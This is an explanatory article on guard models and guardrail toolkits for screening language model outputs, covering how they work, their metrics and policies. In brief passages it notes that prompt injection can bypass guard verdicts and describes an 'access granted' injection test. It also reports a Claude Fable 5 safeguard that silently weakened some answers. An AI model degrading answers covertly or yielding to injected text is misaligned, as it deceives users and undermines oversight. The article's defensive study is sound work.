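# Guardrail Classifiers and Critic Agents for Screening Language Model Outputs

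## What it means to screen a model's output

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. Many products that use one also screen its output, which means they use a second program to check whether the text can be sent to the user. The model that writes the answer is called the generator. The second program is usually a guardrail classifier, or guard model, a separate model that is usually smaller than the generator and labels a prompt or an answer as allowed or not under a policy. The policy is the product's written rules on what content is permitted. Other screens look for false statements, and some of these are critics, which are models that review a draft and return objections.

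Two of the best-known tools date from 2023, when the chipmaker NVIDIA described its toolkit NeMo Guardrails and Meta released the guard model Llama Guard. By late 2026 the AI company Anthropic was running classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable models.

### The path of a request

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) uses the worked example of a user asking a chat assistant how to buy a tiger in America. An input check screens the question, the generator writes a response, and an output check screens that response before it reaches the user.

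The input check reads the prompt before the generator does. In NeMo Guardrails, it can allow, alter or reject the prompt, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*. The output check has the same three options for the generator's answer. If a user asks where to buy a tiger, the input check allows the prompt because it breaks no rule. The generator then tells the user to steal one from a zoo. The output check reads this answer and labels it unsafe, under the category for criminal planning. An input check alone would have missed the problem, because only the answer was unsafe.

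The two checks also work from different material. The instructions for Llama Guard 4 in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* require developers to leave out the answer when checking a prompt, and to include both prompt and answer when checking an answer. The prompt matters because it can change what the answer means. "Yes, mix them in equal parts" is fine after a question about oil and vinegar but may be dangerous after one about two cleaning products. But the simpler of two sample output checks in NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog* passes only the answer to the checking model, while the longer one adds the user's message. Some checks cover much more than the latest message. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists stored memory, files and web search results among the material its classifiers review, so text that the user never typed can set off a block.

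An output check has more information than an input check, but it acts later. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* describes the trade-off. An input check stops unsafe content before the generator answers, while an output check gives the generator a chance to answer an unsafe prompt safely and blocks only responses that turn out to be unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests, input checks reduced violations more than output checks did, but also raised the overall refusal rate more. Meta gives no figures and warns that other developers may see different results.

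### What can follow a flag

The simplest response to a flag is to block the text and send a fixed message instead. NeMo Guardrails sends "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that" unless the developer writes a different message. According to AWS, Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for accessing models, returns a preset message when a prompt is flagged and discards the generator's output.

Some actions are milder than blocking an output. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes masking, which replaces a sensitive detail with a tag such as {NAME} and lets the rest of the text through. It also describes a mode that only records the flag, so a developer can see what a check would have blocked before it affects any customer. NVIDIA's toolkit can let a doubtful answer through with a warning that it may be inaccurate.

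A system can also try again. If the classifier flagged the request, sending it to the same model again often fails because the offending text is still in the conversation and triggers the same block, as Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic's apps therefore re-run most flagged Fable requests on a less capable model, show a notice and label the answer with the model that wrote it. They don't re-run requests that try to extract the model's hidden reasoning. Finally, a system can hold the answer for a person to review, which suits a letter going out tomorrow much better than a live chat.

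Any action a screen takes may or may not be visible to the user. When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a paragraph in the model's 319-page safety document disclosed that Fable would weaken its answers to certain requests about building advanced AI without telling the user. Researchers and developers objected within hours, and Anthropic apologized and promised to make the safeguard visible (Willison, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Besides raising a question of honesty, hidden actions make classifiers harder to improve, because users cannot report wrong flags they never notice. Anthropic relies on such reports to narrow its classifiers.

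The classifier carries out none of these actions. Llama Guard, for example, is a model that reads a conversation and returns only a verdict. NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit that sits between the application and the generator, runs the checks in order and acts on their verdicts. Lists of "guardrails" often include both, as if a developer had to pick one, but the toolkit can call the model. In NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard Integration*, the developer names Llama Guard in a configuration file and switches it on for input and output. The toolkit then receives a yes or no on whether the text is allowed, with a list of any violated categories. If the answer is no, it sends the refusal and stops.

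NVIDIA's *Default Guardrail Configurations* includes a setup named "default" that applies no safety checks and passes every request to the model unchanged, so installing the toolkit does not by itself screen anything.

### Why add a second model

Developers already train generators to refuse harmful requests, but a second model can add checks that are easier to change. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) calls each check or rule a rail, and distinguishes embedded rails, which are trained into the generator, from programmable rails, which sit outside it. The company deploying the product cannot easily change an embedded rail, and adding a new one usually takes a large set of examples labeled by people. The company can rewrite a programmable rail, and can keep it when moving to another generator.

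A check outside the model can be changed after launch, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier. The company released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. It then rewrote the classifier's rules to allow benign uses and retrained it on new data. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), biology-related flags, which trigger a switch to a weaker model, fell by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally flags harmful content, but it does not report how many harmful requests now get past.

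The other reason to screen is that a second check can catch what the generator lets through. Rebedea and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo on equal numbers of harmful and helpful prompts. On its own, the model blocked 93% of the harmful ones. Adding both an input and an output check raised this to close to 99%, so the share of harmful prompts that got through fell from about 7% to about 1%, but the system also turned away 2% of the helpful ones. The test was fairly easy, though. The harmful prompts were those with the highest harm scores in their collection, and the helpful ones came from a different collection, so the hard cases in the middle were mostly missing.

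Rebedea and colleagues advise against relying on outside rails alone. A guard model is also a language model and has its own weaknesses. Inan and colleagues warn that prompt injection, text crafted to override a model's instructions, may alter or bypass Llama Guard's verdicts. Anyone who runs both layers should record each layer's refusals separately, because retraining the classifier will not fix a generator that refuses too much.

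### Why older moderation tools fitted badly

Websites had used automatic moderation for years before chat assistants arrived, and reusing it was the obvious first move. Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores comments for toxicity, insults, threats and the like. OpenAI and Microsoft offered comparable services. Inan and colleagues found four things wrong with them for this job:

- None treated the user and the assistant differently, although users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly provide it. A question about how poisons work and a recipe for one call for different rules.
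- Each enforced a fixed policy, so a developer could not add a rule.
- Each was available only as a remote service, which ruled out further training on a developer's own examples.
- All ran on small models, with less ability than a large language model to interpret what they read.

Model outputs also differ in length and style from the comments people post. Moderation of human posts had dealt mainly with hate speech, but an assistant can also give harmful help in polite language, such as helping a user plan a burglary.

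Meta's test results show the mismatch. The scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a check catches violations without flagging acceptable text. On answers about guns and illegal weapons, Llama Guard scored 0.716, OpenAI's service 0.060 and Perspective 0.048. But Meta had labeled this test set under its own policy, and Perspective has no category for weapons. On a set of prompts labeled under OpenAI's policy, OpenAI's service scored slightly higher than Llama Guard, 0.856 to 0.847, when Llama Guard was given only the category descriptions. The older tools worked reasonably well for their own task, but they applied their developers' rules, which users could not change. Perspective is closing. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day and cites reduced demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

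### Allowed is not the same as true

An airline's assistant might tell a customer, "Thank you for your patience! Your ticket is fully refundable until the day you fly," when the ticket is nonrefundable.

Llama Guard 4 checks outputs against a policy with fourteen categories, including violent crimes, hate, privacy, sexual content and abuse of code interpreters. The sentence falls under none of them, so "safe" is the correct verdict, even though the customer is about to lose the fare. A better classifier would not help, because the sentence does not violate this policy. An output can also be true and still violate a policy. For example, any sensible policy would prohibit accurate instructions for making nerve gas.

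Unlike a policy check, a truth check needs evidence, which for the airline means the fare rules. The fact-checking rail in NeMo Guardrails gives a model the evidence and the answer and asks whether the evidence supports the answer, with an instruction to ignore outside knowledge. An answer that the given evidence supports is called grounded, but it can still be wrong, for example if the fare rules on file are last year's. Where there are no documents to consult, a separate rail in the toolkit has the generator answer the same question again, twice by default, and checks whether the answers agree, though an error that the generator makes every time would still pass.

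The two questions overlap in a few places. Llama Guard 4's defamation category covers statements that are "both verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation", and its elections category covers factual errors about how and when to vote. Meta acknowledges that such categories may require current factual knowledge, and recommends more complex systems for products where these categories matter a great deal. A wrong polling date violates the policy, but a classifier that reads only the conversation will catch it reliably only if its training included the right date.

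### Counting the errors

Policy checks and truth checks can both fail by missing a bad output or flagging an acceptable one. A test set for a policy check could measure both errors with 200 answers, 100 that violate the policy and 100 that are acceptable.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating answers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable answers | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

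Recall is the share of violating content that the check catches: 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable content that it wrongly flags: 10 of 100, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged content that really violates the policy: 80 of 90, or 88.9%. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.889 × 0.80 / (0.889 + 0.80) = 84.2%

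F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a check has a high F1 only if both are high.

Most guard models can supply a score as well as a verdict. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes using the probability of the first word-piece of the guard model's reply as the score for "unsafe". The developer then picks a threshold, the score above which the check flags content. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also flags more acceptable answers. If a lower threshold in the example flagged 90 violating answers and 25 acceptable ones, recall would rise to 90% and the false positive rate to 25%, while precision would drop to 78.3%.

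Meta reports that Llama Guard 4 has a recall of 69%, a false positive rate of 11% and an F1 of 61% when checking English answers in Meta's own test set. So the model misses about three violating answers in ten and flags about one acceptable answer in nine. These figures are averages that give thirteen categories equal weight, and they could be quite different for a product whose violations are mostly of one kind. With equal numbers of violating and acceptable answers, the same recall and false positive rate would give an F1 of about 77%. The reported F1 is probably lower in part because the test set has more acceptable answers than violating ones, which leads to more false flags and so lowers precision.

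## Choosing a classifier and giving it a policy

Llama Guard 4 is the latest model in a line that began in December 2023, and many other guard models reuse parts of the original design. The first Llama Guard is no longer a good choice for a new system, but Inan and colleagues described it in detail, and their description shows how a guard model uses a policy to produce a verdict.

### How Llama Guard applies a policy

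The first Llama Guard has seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Meta took Llama 2, a general-purpose language model, and trained it further on one task. The result still works by continuing a text, so the developer has to put the whole task into its prompt. The prompt has four parts:

- the guidelines, which are numbered categories, each with a plain description of what is safe and what is unsafe
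- an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's
- the conversation, which can have one exchange or many
- the output format

Meta wrote a sample taxonomy of six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, regulated or controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. The descriptions contain rules that the category names don't suggest. For example, when a user expresses an intent to self-harm, any answer that doesn't link to health resources is a violation, even if it is entirely supportive. Criminal planning covers only crimes that don't fit another category, such as theft and arson.

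In the tiger example, the developer checks the output by prompting Llama Guard to look for unsafe content in the "Agent" messages. The prompt lists the categories as O1, O2 and so on, followed by the user's question and the reply ("Go to the zoo, steal one"). It ends with the required format, which is a first line of "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the verdict is unsafe, a second line with the violated categories. Llama Guard returns "unsafe" and then "O3", the code for criminal planning. To check the question, the developer changes "Agent" to "User" in the instruction, and Llama Guard returns "safe". One model can do both checks because only the wording of the task changes.

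The first line also supplies the score that the developer compares with the threshold. In Llama Guard's vocabulary, "safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token (a word or piece of a word), so the probability of "unsafe" as the first token can serve as the score. A developer who doesn't need the categories can save time by stopping the model before it writes the second line. To get a score for one category, the developer lists only that category in the prompt, so separate scores for all six take six runs.

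### Training the model to follow its list

Meta started with conversations that Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness. It kept only the first user message of each and had one of its own Llama models write new replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Its in-house red team, which usually looks for ways to make models misbehave, then labeled every prompt and every reply as safe or unsafe and assigned a category. Meta used three quarters of the resulting 13,997 labeled prompt-response pairs for training and the rest for testing.

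The categories are very uneven in size, with 4,292 responses for criminal planning and 96 for suicide and self-harm. A random split would leave about 72 self-harm responses for training and 24 for testing. A developer of a mental health product can't learn much from Llama Guard's test score of 0.943 on this category when it is based on that few violating examples.

A model trained on these examples alone might learn that theft is always unsafe and ignore the list of categories in its prompt. To prevent this, Meta altered some of the training examples. In some, it deleted categories that the example did not violate and kept the verdict. In others, it deleted every category that the example violated and changed the verdict to "safe". For example, advice on stealing a tiger is labeled safe if criminal planning is not on the list. Meta also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could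 not learn that O3 always means criminal planning.

The scores for single categories partly show whether this worked. The prompt listed one category at a time, and content that violated any of the other five counted as acceptable. On responses, Llama Guard scored between 0.716 and 0.943, depending on the category, and 0.953 when it only had to judge whether a response was unsafe. Following a shortened list was harder for it than spotting harm in general, at least in some categories.

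### Area under the precision-recall curve

All these scores measure the area under the precision-recall curve, which rates a classifier across every threshold at once. To calculate it, a tester ranks the answers from the highest score to the lowest and lowers the threshold past them one at a time. Each step gives a recall and a precision. The tester plots precision against recall and measures the area under the line, usually with this sum:

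area = Σ (recall at this step − recall at the previous step) × precision at this step

Suppose a test has five answers, two of which violate the policy, and the classifier ranks the violating answers first and third. Flagging only the first answer raises recall from 0 to 50%, with 100% precision. Lowering the threshold to flag the top three raises recall to 100%, but one of the three is acceptable, so precision falls to 66.7%. The area under the precision-recall curve is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.667 = 0.83. A perfect ranking would score 1. Random scores would give an area near the share of violating answers in the test, which is about 0.53 for the responses Meta labeled.

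This metric is useful for comparing models before anyone has chosen a threshold. But it cannot be compared with an F1 score, which describes a single threshold, and it can change between test sets just because one contains more violations.

| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI's moderation service | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own responses | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation set (prompts) | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
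| ToxicChat (prompts) | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

On OpenAI's data, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with Meta's categories in its prompt and 0.847 with OpenAI's. It reached 0.872, above OpenAI's own service, when Meta added two to four examples per category. In this test, examples helped more than category descriptions did. All three tools did much worse on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between users and a chatbot, which none of them had trained on.

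Inan and colleagues also trained Llama Guard further on ToxicChat. With only 20% of the training data, it did about as well as the plain Llama 2 model trained on all of it. A team with a few labels of its own may therefore do better to start from an existing guard model than from a general one, even if the guard model was trained on a different policy.

These results are out of date, since the comparison used services from 2023 and Meta has released three newer versions. The drop from 0.953 to 0.626 is still a good reason to be cautious about scores on a developer's own test set.

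### From Llama Guard 2 to Llama Guard 4

Meta rebuilt the guard model each time it released a new family of general models. The second version has eight billion parameters and builds on Llama 3, according to OpenRouter's *LlamaGuard 2 8B*. Llama Guard 3 builds on Llama 3.1 and supports eight languages. Its taxonomy has thirteen hazards defined by MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, plus a fourteenth category for abuse of code interpreters. Meta hoped a shared list would make guard models easier to compare. It also trained Llama Guard 3 on harmless prompts that language models tend to refuse, to reduce false flags. A version with one billion parameters covers the thirteen hazards, according to Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-1B*.

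Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, has 12 billion parameters and accepts text and images. Meta made it by cutting down a larger model, Llama 4 Scout. Each of Scout's mixture-of-experts layers has one shared block that processes every token and sixteen that specialize. Meta deleted the sixteen, kept the shared block, and trained what remained on safety data, with about three parts text-only data to one part text with images. The resulting model runs on a single graphics processor.

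Its recall varies a lot by type of content. Meta reports an average of 43% across seven other languages, compared with 69% on English answers. Recall is 41% for conversations with a single image, so the model misses nearly six in ten violating answers there.

The reports on the two versions also show how much a score depends on the test. Meta reported an F1 of 93.9% on English responses when it released Llama Guard 3. It later reported 61% for Llama Guard 4 and called this an eight-point improvement over Llama Guard 3, so the same model must have scored about 53% on the newer test. Meta weighted categories equally in the newer figure, which probably explains part of the drop, and the test itself may be harder.

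Meta doesn't appear to have replaced Llama Guard 4. Two technical reports from the summer of 2026 still use it as the Meta model in their comparisons: Mistral AI's *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026).

### Other guard models with categories built in

Other developers also trained language models to classify, but changed what the models output. WildGuard, a text model with seven billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The refusal label is useful for measuring a whole system because a response labeled "safe" could be either harmless help or a refusal, and only harmless help is good for the product.

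Google's ShieldGemma returns a score. IBM's Granite Guardian covers more than harmful content. *How to use a "guardrail" model with Mini Me* (k33g, 2026) lists its three main uses: checking the safety of prompts and responses, the quality of answers based on retrieved documents, and an agent's calls to software tools for errors. The second is a truth check in the sense of the previous section, since it includes whether the answer is faithful to the documents. A team that needs both safety and truth checks could run one model for both, but it would still have to test each separately.

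NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard v3 closely resembles Llama Guard. It builds on Meta's Llama 3.1, and its prompt repeats much of Llama Guard's wording. But it classifies the user's message and the assistant's response in one run and returns the two verdicts in separate fields. In an example from NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025), a user asks in Hindi for help getting an AK-47 for self-defense, and the assistant refuses and suggests legal alternatives. The guard marks the request unsafe, the response safe, and the category as guns and illegal weapons. The output has only one field for categories, so if both the request and the response had broken rules, the application could not tell which rule each had broken.

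The model covers nine languages and 23 categories, which include profanity, political misinformation, "immoral/unethical" and "needs caution". A team that adopts the whole list will block a good deal of lawful speech, but the developer can edit the list in the prompt and add categories that were not in the training data.

Qwen3Guard, from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, labels prompts and responses in many languages. Qwen (2025) describes verdicts that come with a risk level as well as a category. Between "safe" and "unsafe" there is a third label, "controversial", for content that one product would allow and another would not. A children's tutor can treat controversial content as unsafe, and a forum for adults can treat it as safe. This works like a choice between two ready-made thresholds, and neither setting requires new training. (A separate version of the model classifies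 text token by token as the generator writes it.)

The extra label complicates comparisons with models that have only two. Calvi and colleagues scored Qwen3Guard once with controversial content counted as unsafe and once with it counted as safe, then averaged the two scores. That is a fair way to rank many models, but the average doesn't show how the model performs in either setting a developer could use.

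A built-in policy can also miss harm that only a specialist would notice. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to hide high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so this is a request for help with misleading accounts. A general guard model may not flag it. The ExpGuard team collected 2,646 technical terms from finance, medicine and law and used a language model to write harmful prompts around them. The resulting guard beat WildGuard by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on responses, on a test set that the same team built and domain experts labeled.

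ExpGuard has its own policy built in, and some of it is debatable. One of its harmful examples is a question about how to place arbitrage bets, which means betting on every outcome at different bookmakers to guarantee a profit. The explanation is that arbitrage betting isn't always illegal but many platforms forbid it. A bookmaker might want to block that question, while a personal finance site might be willing to answer it.

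### Classifiers that take the developer's own policy

A developer who disagrees with a classifier's built-in policy can retrain the classifier or use one designed to take a new policy with each request. The sizes and descriptions in the following table come from Calvi and colleagues' comparison.

| Model | Parameters | Input | Output | Designed for a changeable policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 7 billion | Text | Label | No |
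| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | Text | Label | No |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 8 billion | Text | Label | No |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | Text and images | Label | No |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | Text | Score | Yes |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | Text and images | Score | Yes |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 4 billion | Text and images | Label | Yes |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | Text | Reasoning and label | Yes |

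The distinction in the table's last column is a matter of degree. Llama Guard learned in training to follow a shortened list of categories, and NVIDIA allows new ones in Nemotron Safety Guard's prompt, yet the table has "No" for both families. OpenAI groups ShieldGemma with the models that have fixed definitions. A developer can put a new rule into almost any of these models' prompts, but the model may not apply it reliably.

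Shieldstral's training results show how large the gap can be. The model receives the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", together with the text or image to judge. It compares its raw scores for the next token being "yes" (z_yes) or "no" (z_no):

score = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

If the raw scores are 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the result is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or 0.88, which is above the usual threshold of 0.5. The method is similar to Llama Guard's use of the first token. But Shieldstral checks one concern per run, so a policy with ten separate questions needs ten runs.

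Calvi and colleagues first trained a version of the model on public safety datasets and tested it on categories worded and grouped differently from those in training. Its precision was 91%, but its recall, the share of violations it caught, was only 46%. They then had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each one violated one category but not a closely related one, and trained the guard to answer "yes" when asked about the first and "no" when asked about the second. Recall rose to 95%, but precision fell to 76%. Blending several trained versions raised precision to 92% and lowered recall to 86%, and the final model reached an F1 of 91.3% on a separate test of the same kind. The team wrote the test categories itself and generated the texts with language models, so a real company's policy may well be harder for the model.

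According to Ponak, in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, Mistral AI built Shieldstral to screen the datasets it uses to fine-tune its models and to moderate inputs and outputs in its product Vibe. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* points out that the same content can be fine in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental health platform.

### Writing a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard

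OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a whole policy document and writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. It comes in versions with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, and anyone can download either. The policy goes in the system prompt, and the content to judge goes in the user message. The developer can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high.

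OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends four sections for the policy. The first tells the model what to do and how to answer. The second defines the key terms. The third describes what violates the policy and what doesn't, and the fourth gives four to six short borderline examples. The guide advises leaving out words like "generally" and "usually" because they cause confusion and false flags. Where two rules can conflict, the policy should state which takes precedence, and there should be a way to send unclear cases to a human reviewer.

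The model can handle a policy of about 10,000 tokens, but early testing suggested that 400 to 600 tokens, roughly a page of text, works best. Many companies' content rules are far longer. OpenAI suggests compressing each policy to 300 to 600 tokens if it has many categories.

The guide's sample policy on spam shows how much detail fits into that space. A cold advertisement for an online course counts as likely spam. A promise of 10,000 new followers overnight is high-risk spam, and a message that asks for the reader's password is malicious and is escalated. Every item gets two labels, one for whether the text is spam and one for whether it asks for spam. For example, "Write a sales blast message with 10 links" is labeled as a request for spam but not as spam. Llama Guard makes a similar distinction by judging user and assistant messages separately.

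A developer can put several policies into one prompt, though this lowers accuracy somewhat. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) counts a test item as correct only if the model gets every policy right. The smaller model scored 43.6%, the larger one 46.3%, and gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI's large general model of the time, 43.2%. Accuracy on each individual policy can be much higher than these figures. With ten policies, for instance, a model that was right 92% of the time on each would get all ten right on about 43% of items, if its errors were independent.

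On public test sets, where the model only has to decide whether a prompt is unsafe, the 20-billion-parameter model has an F1 of 82.9% on OpenAI's moderation set and 79.9% on ToxicChat. The 120-billion-parameter model does no better, with 82.9% and 79.3%. The general model that OpenAI trained further to make the smaller version scored 78.7% and 75.9%, so safety training added about four points. The moderation set favors OpenAI's models, since OpenAI collected it and used its own internal policies for the test.

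OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labeled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard working from a policy alone. It recommends considering a dedicated classifier for complex risks where accuracy matters most. It also warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's time and computing requirements make it hard to run on all of a platform's content.

The content under review can also be a weak point. OpenAI tested whether a user message could trick the model into saying "access granted" against its standing instructions. The 20-billion-parameter safeguard model resisted 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the general model it was built from. OpenAI considers this less important for a tool that users don't talk to directly, and the test used ordinary chat rather than classification. But a guard model receives the text it judges in the same position as those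 user messages, and some of that text comes from people who want a particular verdict.

### Whether reasoning helps

Models that reason before answering often accept a changeable policy too, but a model can have either feature without the other. Shieldstral takes a policy and answers in one token. DynaGuard, a research model from 2025, takes a written policy and can answer at once or reason first. GuardReasoner, also from 2025, is trained to reason before it classifies, and *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) extends the approach to images, video and audio.

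Written reasoning helps moderators review decisions. A moderator who sees that the guard misread rule 4 can rewrite that rule, whereas a score of 0.7 doesn't show what to change. But the reasoning can be wrong even when the verdict is right. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include invented material, even language that doesn't reflect the policy it was given. The reasoning is therefore more useful for finding errors than for documenting why the system blocked someone.

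NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 can run with reasoning on or off, which allows a direct comparison of its accuracy in the two modes. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) reports the F1 for nine kinds of custom policy, four from a benchmark that accompanied DynaGuard and five from another called CoSA. The table shows some of the largest differences.

| Custom policy | F1 without reasoning | F1 with reasoning |
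|---|---|---|
| Game development | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Tax | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| General safety | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Film production | 0.86 | 0.73 |

The simple average across all nine is 0.85 with or without reasoning. Reasoning helped with game development about as much as it hurt with film production, and nothing in the results explains why. Singh and colleagues therefore don't treat reasoning as more accurate, and they recommend direct answers where speed matters.

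Some evidence favors reasoning. On Shieldstral's test of unfamiliar categories, gpt-oss-safeguard came first with an F1 of 94.1%, ahead of Shieldstral's 91.3%. Calvi and colleagues attribute this partly to reasoning, which can break a new policy into more familiar parts. But gpt-oss-safeguard is also nearly seven times as large, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of size. A developer should test the actual policy with and without reasoning, and has little reason to use reasoning on every item before seeing the results.

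A guard model can save time and computation by reasoning only on request. YuFeng-XGuard-Reason, a guard model from Alibaba, gives its initial decision in the first token it generates and explains it afterward if someone asks. The user doesn't have to wait for the explanation, but reasoning written after the decision cannot improve it.

### Matching the classifier to the product

*Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) suggests comparing models on accuracy under one's own policy, cost at the expected volume, speed, and how easily they adapt to a policy change. No model is best on all four.

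A classifier that takes its policy at run time has a clear advantage if the policy changes often. A company can edit the policy and enforce the new rule the same day. It can also test a draft policy on old content to see what it would have flagged before it affects any users. In NVIDIA's example for Nemotron 3.5, a user asks about using supplements to lower cholesterol. Under the default policy, the classifier marks the question unsafe, which could make a nutrition app unusable. Under a custom policy that permits general health advice, the classifier marks it safe.

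If the policy is stable and the company has tens of thousands of reliable labels, a trained classifier will probably be more accurate and cheaper to run. For most new products, the company has no such labels. It can start with a written policy and a few examples, save the decisions that human reviewers correct, and train a classifier later. Larger models can supply some of the labels. ExpGuard used three models from different developers to categorize each item and kept an item only if at least two chose the same category. Using different developers reduces the chance that all three models misread the same technical term, but doesn't eliminate it, and a classifier trained on these labels will learn whatever mistakes remain.

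A product doesn't need a custom policy if its rules match the classifier's built-in categories. Many general chat assistants could start with Llama Guard 4 or Qwen3Guard and adjust the category list or the treatment of controversial content. It is worth checking for mismatches in advance. For example, Llama Guard 4 has a category for specialized financial, medical or legal advice, which would be a nuisance in an assistant built to explain medical bills.

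A list of supported languages is not enough to judge how well a classifier handles each one. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 was trained on twelve languages, but people wrote the prompts in English and Google Translate produced the other versions, so slang and insults that have no English original are unlikely to be well represented. Scores also vary greatly between multilingual sets of harmful prompts. The same model has an F1 of 0.95 on MultiJail and 0.72 on XSafety. A product with mostly Thai users needs a test written in Thai by Thai speakers.

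Products that accept images have fewer options because gpt-oss-safeguard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard handle only text. Llama Guard 4 accepts several images at once, while Nemotron 3.5 accepts one. Nemotron 3.5 wrongly flagged 3% of harmless exam-style questions with images and 6% of harmless questions about scanned documents. Singh and colleagues suspect this happens because forms and documents look like private information. At the 6% rate, an insurer whose customers upload claims all day would soon have many harmless claims flagged.

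The time each check takes narrows the choice further. Singh and colleagues measured this with no other requests waiting. On text with custom policies, Nemotron 3.5 took about 33 milliseconds without reasoning and Llama Guard 4 took 44. With an image, the times were 76 and 118 milliseconds. Few users would notice any of these delays in a chat. According to Ponak and colleagues, generative models take seconds per check, which would be too slow for live chat but acceptable for a review queue.

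Newer models are designed to apply a custom policy without that delay. Musubi's PolicyLM, released in October 2026, has 1.7 billion parameters and can score several of the developer's categories in a single run, giving each a score between 0 and 1. It writes no explanation, so a team that wants reasons for borderline cases would need a second model.

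## Placing the checks and screening an answer as it streams

NeMo Guardrails is a useful example of how software places its checks, because NVIDIA publishes both the documentation and the code.

### A proxy between the user and the generator

The toolkit acts as a proxy, receiving each message first and deciding whether and how to call the generator. The developer writes the rules in Colang, a small language that mixes English phrases with Python-like code. The rules are flows, which are sequences of events and actions. In one flow from Rebedea and colleagues, every message from the bot triggers an output check. If the message fails, the toolkit removes it and tells the user that the message broke the moderation rules.

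Flows can also steer the conversation. The toolkit first has a language model reduce the user's message to a short description, such as "ask about headline numbers", using the developer's most similar examples as a guide. If a flow begins with that description, the toolkit follows it. Otherwise, the language model proposes the next step. The model then writes the reply. A bank that wants its assistant to stay out of politics could write a flow that deflects political questions.

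In the 2023 version, this steering took about three times as long as a plain call to the generator and cost about three times as much. It also depends on the toolkit recognizing what the user wants. On a test with 77 kinds of banking request, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 picked the right description 77% of the time when it could draw on all the examples, and 50% of the time with one example per kind. A product that only needs content checks can omit these flows.

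NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* sorts rails by when they run:

- input rails, when the user's message arrives
- retrieval rails, after the application has fetched documents for the generator to use
- dialog rails, after the toolkit has worked out what the user wants
- execution rails, before and after the system calls a tool
- output rails, when the generator has produced text

(Rebedea and colleagues used "execution rail" more broadly, for any check that runs custom code, so their moderation results appear under that name.)

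Where a rail sits determines what it can prevent. If a retrieved document contains a customer's phone number, a retrieval rail can mask the number before the generator reads it. An output rail would have to find the number in the answer.

Input rails also need more thought about strictness than output rails do. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), public test sets differ much more in which prompts they label unsafe than in which responses they do. Some of their makers let borderline prompts through and rely on the generator to answer safely, while others want to block them. When the larger Qwen3Guard model counted "controversial" prompts as unsafe, its F1 was 68.8% on OpenAI's moderation set and 91.4% on Aegis, a stricter set. Counting them as safe changed the scores to 81.3% and 76.0%. On seven sets of English responses, the same switch changed F1 by at most 6.3 points,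 and usually by less than two. A product with a dependable output rail can probably use a lenient input rail.

### How an output rail gets its verdict

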